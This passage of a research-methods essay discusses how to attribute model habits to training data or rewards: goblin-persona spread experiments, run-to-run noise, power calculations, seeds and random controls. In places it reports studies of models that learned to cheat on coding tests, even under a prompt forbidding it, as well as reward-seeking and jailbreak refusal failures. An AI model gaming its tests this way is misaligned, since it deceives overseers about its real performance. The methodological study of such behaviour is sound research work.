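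Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately trained small open models to mention goblins. They took 10,000 user requests from a public SFT dataset and had Qwen3 4B answer them as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions goblins. They kept the answers that mentioned goblins, then trained models to imitate them under various system prompts.

One experiment trained models on the goblin answers with no system prompt, with a persona prompt, or with first one and then the other. Training with no system prompt resembles having goblins in general SFT data, while training with a persona prompt resembles teaching the habit only under a personality. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins under prompts other than the persona used in training, averaged over three personas.

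| Goblin training without a system prompt | Goblin training under a persona | Goblins under other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | 0.4% |
| Yes | No | 46.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 68.0% |

The missing combination is the original model, which presumably almost never mentioned goblins. If its rate was zero, persona training added 0.4 percentage points by itself but 21.6 after the general training. Without the persona training, the last model would still mention goblins in 46.4% of answers.

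The 0.4% is a problem for the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, because a goblin habit learned only under a persona hardly spread beyond it. A related test used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the persona, and the habit again appeared mostly under that prompt.

The difference may come from the training method. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit with SFT, while OpenAI used a reward in reinforcement learning. Separately, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 4B on coding problems with a test it could cheat. It learned to cheat under a programmer's prompt, then cheated in 42 to 55% of answers under other prompts, including one that forbade cheating. But the programmer's prompt may also be closer to the model's normal behaviour than a nerdy mentor's is. Across the 15 prompts used for SFT, behaviours usually spread further when the training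 prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. When a model had goblin training without a system prompt and later learned sycophancy under a persona, the sycophancy spread more widely. A commercial model has had a great deal of general training, so a habit taught under one personality might spread further than it did in these small models.

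They also found a way to limit a habit's spread beyond the prompt used in training. During training, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt. In Qwen3 4B models that had learned to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, this cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% while leaving them common under the training prompt. A developer could therefore keep a playful personality and limit its spread without first finding out which data or reward caused it.

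### Separating the reward from the data

The four-model design suggested earlier for sycophancy would work here too. OpenAI would train four models from the same pre-SFT checkpoint, two with the Nerdy reward and two without it. In each pair, one model would be trained on the original SFT data and the other on filtered data. OpenAI would then count mentions of goblins in each model's answers to ordinary requests, without the Nerdy prompt.

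Write F(reward, data) for the resulting rate, with 1 where the reward or the creature examples are present and 0 where they are absent. The reward's effect with the original data is F(1, 1) − F(0, 1), and its effect with filtered data is F(1, 0) − F(0, 0). The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

interaction = [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)] − [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)]

An interaction near zero means the effects of the changes add up, as in the three-generation example. A positive interaction means each change makes the other more harmful, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other. The small goblin experiment used persona training in place of the reward. With a rate of zero for the original model, the interaction is (68.0 − 46.4) − 0.4 = 21.2 points.

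As a control, the unfiltered versions need the usual random deletion, here of examples that contain no creatures. Dropping the whole Nerdy reward would also stop the model from learning the rest of the style, so fewer goblins might only mean that the model had become less playful. A better edit would keep the reward but correct its scores so that creature words don't raise them.

These four versions would show what sustains the habit in the current generation, but not what started it. To find out what started it, OpenAI would have to retrain the first model that was trained with the reward, this time without it, and use the new model's responses as training data for its successors. Doing this at full scale would be very expensive, though a chain of small models could test whether the loop works as described.

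Recording which model wrote each SFT response would take less work. OpenAI could then check whether the goblin examples came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. It could also remove all of those models' responses, including ones with habits that nobody has noticed yet. A word filter would miss those habits because it catches only words that someone has thought to look for, such as "raccoon" and "pigeon".

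## How much identical training runs differ, and how many are needed

Two models trained with the same reward on the same data would still differ somewhat, so a difference between models in the four-model goblin design would not necessarily come from the reward or the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much identically trained models differ, using prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

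They took 75 base models with a billion parameters, pretrained on 25 datasets with three random seeds per dataset. They put every base model through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. The training followed Ai2's recipe for OLMo 2 1B without the final reinforcement learning. It consisted of SFT on the Tülu 3 data, then DPO on OLMo 2's comparisons. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier marked the refusals.

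For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining dataset, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training on one base model therefore gives a model with almost the same weak points, whereas repeating the pretraining changes them nearly as much as switching to another dataset does. Xiao and Aranguri avoided this larger source of variation, as most retraining experiments do, by retraining OLMo 2 from one fixed SFT model. Strictly, their result applies only to that starting model, and the same comparisons might affect a model from another pretraining run differently.

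A shift that affects all prompts equally doesn't change a correlation, so the overall failure rate can vary even when the pattern across prompts does not. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the base model for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 points. Given these shares, the order of the safety examples alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points.

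### Other measurements

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, with five seeds per setting, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Across 20 settings (two models, two datasets and five training lengths), the widest gap between seeds was for a Llama model with a billion parameters, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A typical gap would be smaller. The models also sampled their answers at random, which adds noise.

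Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. They estimated the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

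In the same three runs, all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise between runs separately for each behaviour they study.

How much runs differ also depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers and measured how often each model gave the answer favored by most Democrats rather than the one favored by most Republicans. They repeated five training sequences with three seeds. Some sequences included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. The table shows the standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points.

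| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO to SFT reduced the variation between runs in all three models. GRPO often increased it, perhaps because the model generates its own training answers, so an early difference between two runs also changes their later training data. But the pattern is not consistent enough to assume, without measuring, that a reinforcement learning run is three times as noisy as a DPO run.

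Noise between training runs can be large enough to change the sign of an effect. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, then measured how much the model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning. Three runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant when test items were the unit of analysis, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

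Mendi and Bent argue that the unit of analysis should be the training run. A second reward, meant to make the model rely more on its reasoning, gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 in three runs. These results look more consistent than the first reward's, but the averages for the two rewards differ by only 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so six runs were too few to tell the rewards apart.

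### Noise from training and noise from testing

Suppose researchers train k models with the same recipe and give each one n test prompts. The average failure rate then has this variance:

variance of the average = (run variance) / k + (prompt variance) / (kn)

The run variance measures how much the models' true failure rates differ. The prompt variance measures how much individual answers differ. If each answer either fails or doesn't, the prompt variance is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. The table assumes a failure rate of 40% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs.

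| Runs | Prompts per run | Total answers | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |

More prompts shrink only the second term, so the error with a single run never falls below 4 points. Ten runs with 100 prompts each give half the error of one run with 100,000 prompts.

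The formula treats every answer as an independent draw. If all the models answer the same prompts, an unusually hard set affects them all, and comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels most of that effect. But *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that such a comparison does not remove variation from training. On the same 608 mathematics questions, three runs of one recipe differed by 0.16 points, while two runs of another differed by more than 2 points.

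Evaluation noise can also come from the hardware. In the same work, one unchanged model scored from 65.6 to 67.8 on different machines. Researchers who scored the original model on one machine and the edited model on another could mistake this difference for an effect of the edit.

When repeated runs agree closely, the remaining spread may be entirely evaluation noise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b five times on synthetic documents about who prefers which coding style. The models used the style under test in 82 to 88% of answers midway through training and in 82 to 86% at the end. With 200 to 245 usable answers per model, sampling error alone would spread five scores over about 6 points, so the models may have differed very little.

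Højmark and colleagues call this spread a lower bound on the true variation, because any two of the five datasets shared more than 80% of their documents. The overlap matters less for a retraining experiment that reuses exactly the same data. But they tested only one setting, with an older version of their recipe.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) also found that three reinforcement learning runs with nearly identical settings differed fairly little. Their average scores differed by 1.6 points on one group of benchmarks and 2.0 points on another. Scores on individual benchmarks with only 50 to 127 tasks differed by up to 5.3 points, which the paper attributes mostly to evaluation noise. A developer who tracked only one small benchmark could therefore have greatly overestimated how much the models differed.

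### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose researchers train k models on the original data and k on the edited data, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k), and it must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is exactly that large, the observed difference will fall below the threshold half the time.

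Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. This requires a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for k gives an approximate rule:

runs per condition = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / effect² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / effect²

When σ is 4 points, detecting a 5-point drop takes 15.7 × 16/25, or about ten runs per condition. Detecting a 12-point drop takes 15.7 × 16/144 = 1.7, which rounds up to two.

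Two runs are too few in practice, because the rule assumes σ is already known. Researchers who have to estimate σ from the same few runs need a higher threshold, taken from Student's t distribution. For an interval around the average of three runs, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses 4.30 standard errors instead of 1.96. The same threshold applies when comparing two conditions with two runs each, which leaves about a 39% chance of detecting the 12-point drop. That chance rises to 78% with three runs per condition and 94% with four. For the 5-point drop, the correction adds one or two runs to the original ten.

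Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, so small effects quickly become impractical to test. If scores from separate runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per condition, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. It also warns against calculating the standard deviation from checkpoints saved during one run, or from prompts in one test, because neither measures how much separate runs differ.

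The estimate of ten runs per condition to detect a 5-point drop assumes a test large enough to measure each model's failure rate almost exactly. With only 100 prompts and a failure rate near 40%, the variance of each model's score rises from 16 to 40, and the same comparison needs about 25 runs per condition. More prompts would help in this case, because the test adds more noise than training does.

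A few pilot runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Over that range, the rule gives anything from 4 to about 480 runs per condition to detect a 5-point effect. If the noise is similar across conditions, researchers can pool the estimates from each condition. Three runs in each of ten conditions would narrow the interval to 3.4–6.4 points. Liu and colleagues similarly averaged the variance over 11 mixtures of training data.

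These calculations also assume that the noise roughly follows a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that their training instead fails occasionally, with about one run in three coming out about 8 points low. Three runs are very weak evidence for that, but if they are right, four in nine comparisons between two single runs would show a difference of about 8 points.

A permutation test avoids the assumption. It counts how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Ten runs can be divided between two conditions, five in each, in 252 ways. If every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, only that division and the same division with the conditions swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

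*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports this p-value in a comparison of models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Those first trained on synthetic documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and the others had scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the two conditions, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10 however large the effect. With four runs per condition, it can fall to 0.03.

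### Using the same seeds in both conditions

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by training on the original and edited data with the same seeds, then taking the difference in scores for each seed. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − ρ compared with unpaired runs, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed and a correlation of zero would leave it unchanged.

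But a shared seed may not make two runs very similar. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. After safety training, models from these runs correlated with one another and with the original at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic were enough to make the runs diverge. Editing the training data disturbs a run more than that, but post-training is much shorter than pretraining, so the runs have less time to diverge.

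Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order does not make runs much more alike. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

Two training runs are easier to compare if they start from the same trained model than if they use the same seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured models before and after DPO with five seeds. The average gain on one measure was 0.089, with a variation of only 0.010 between seeds. Much of the variation from SFT presumably cancelled out because it affected both scores. Researchers who edit only the DPO data can similarly start the original and edited runs from the same SFT model.

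Pairing runs by seed can even add noise. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2 on text edited to strengthen or weaken the evidence for a grammatical pattern, using the same five seeds for each edit. The seeds with the largest shift under one edit also had the largest opposite shift under the other, so the difference between the two edits had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.09 if the runs had been unrelated. This did not affect the conclusion because the effects were so large, at +0.73 and −0.43.

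Researchers also have to vary everything that would vary in practice. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes DPO code that used the same data order for every seed, so the measured noise did not include variation from data order. Underestimating noise makes a chance difference look like a real effect. In that case the mistake made little difference, because four new runs with reshuffled data stayed within the range of the earlier results.

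### Random edits as a measure of noise

Repeating the original training measures only the variation between identical runs. Repeating the random-edit control with different examples each time also shows how much the result depends on which examples are deleted. The effect of a targeted edit has to be distinguishable from both kinds of variation.

Suppose researchers delete 10% of the data at random in 19 runs and delete a targeted 10% in one. If the targeting had no effect, the targeted run would have the lowest failure rate of the 20 only 5% of the time. The same 19 controls can serve for every targeted edit of that size, so testing another ranking takes only one more run. However, one targeted run gives an imprecise estimate of the effect, even if its failure rate is clearly lower than the controls'.

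A single random control can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied a similar problem by disabling randomly chosen attention heads, which are components of a trained network. Across eight random choices, the results had a standard deviation of 0.4 points in OLMo 1B and 3.5 points in a related model, OLMoE. The paper accepts one control when random removal has little effect and recommends at least five when the effect is large. Deleting training data at random often has a large effect, so at least five controls seems appropriate there.

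Random controls can also overturn a plausible result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected 15,607 training examples for the quality of their reasoning and predicted that these would beat a random selection by more than 2 points. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5, and the one trained on random examples scored 69.0.

### Testing many behaviours

Measuring more behaviours requires no extra training, because the same models can be tested again, but it makes false alarms more likely. Rosser and Lee, for example, studied seven habits in OLMo 3. With seven independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, there is a 30% chance that at least one will look significant.

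The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For seven tests, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.69 standard errors, and the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point drop from ten to sixteen per condition. The correction is somewhat too strict when behaviours rise and fall together. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring run, for example, both logical reasoning and the answer format got worse. Declines like these come from one unlucky run, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

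The number of training runs grows much faster if each behaviour needs its own edit. Testing four ranking methods on seven behaviours at two deletion sizes would require 56 edited datasets, and training on each ten times would take 560 runs, not counting controls.

A related problem is that the best of several edits tends to look more effective than it is. If four equally effective edits get one run each, the best result will on average exceed their true effect by about one standard deviation, or 4 points in the running example. Xiao and Aranguri's 84% reduction was the best of four results. Chance probably doesn't explain most of that reduction, but it could easily explain why one ranking beat another. Retraining with the winning edit and new seeds would give an estimate without this bias.

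### A null result from one run

Suppose a researcher trains one model on the original data and one on the edited data, and their failure rates are equal. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the 95% interval for the edit's effect runs from an 11-point drop to an 11-point rise, even when each model's failure rate is measured without error. If the edit lowered the failure rate by 5 points on average, one run per condition would detect the drop only about 14% of the time, and the edited model would have the higher failure rate 19% of the time.

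In Rosser and Lee's tests, 4 points of variation between runs would raise the threshold for detecting a change from 14 points, based on sampling error alone, to about 18. An edit that reduced a habit by a quarter, from 50% of answers to 37.5%, could appear to have no effect.

To show that an edit has no important effect, researchers need to decide in advance how small an effect would be unimportant. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) covers equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects larger than the chosen limit, rather than whether the data are compatible with zero. With a limit of 5 points in either direction and a standard deviation of 4, an equivalence test needs about 11 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero, which is about as many as a convincing positive result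 needs.

### Cheaper substitutes

The compute needed for repeated training depends mainly on whether the edit is to pretraining or post-training data. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU, so ten runs would take about 150,000 hours. Post-training takes far less compute. Each run in the work on diffusion language models took between a day and a day and a half. At that rate, ten runs each on the original data, the edited data and a random edit would take 30 to 45 days if run one after another.

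Small models are the most obvious substitute because they make it easy to repeat every condition, as the GPT-2 experiment did with five seeds. Chang and colleagues also found that the effect of repeating pretraining was about as strong at 150 and 300 million parameters as at a billion. But using a small model assumes that the larger one learns the failure from the same data and responds to the edit in the same way. Wei and colleagues' added data made three Flan-PaLM models reject false sums but made the smallest accept them, so more runs of the smallest model would have measured its response more precisely without showing how the larger models respond.

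An experiment with adapters such as LoRA relies on a limited change to the model showing the same effect as training all its weights. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 4B and found the same overall trend, but full training exaggerated the imbalance in the data more. An adapter experiment may therefore show the direction of an effect correctly but not its size. Results can also vary widely between adapter runs, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA for the three runs that differed by 7.7 points.

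Influence estimates don't require retraining. They rely on the assumptions that the effect of slightly changing an example's weight predicts the effect of removing the example, and that the effects of many examples add up. The second assumption is false when several sets of examples are each enough to cause the failure.

An estimate from a single trained model also reflects that model's peculiarities. Averaging estimates over several seeds would reduce this problem but requires training several models on the original data. Those models can then be reused for every proposed edit. Influence estimates are most useful for choosing which edits to test, though a high ranking guarantees little, as the deletions in OLMo 3 showed.
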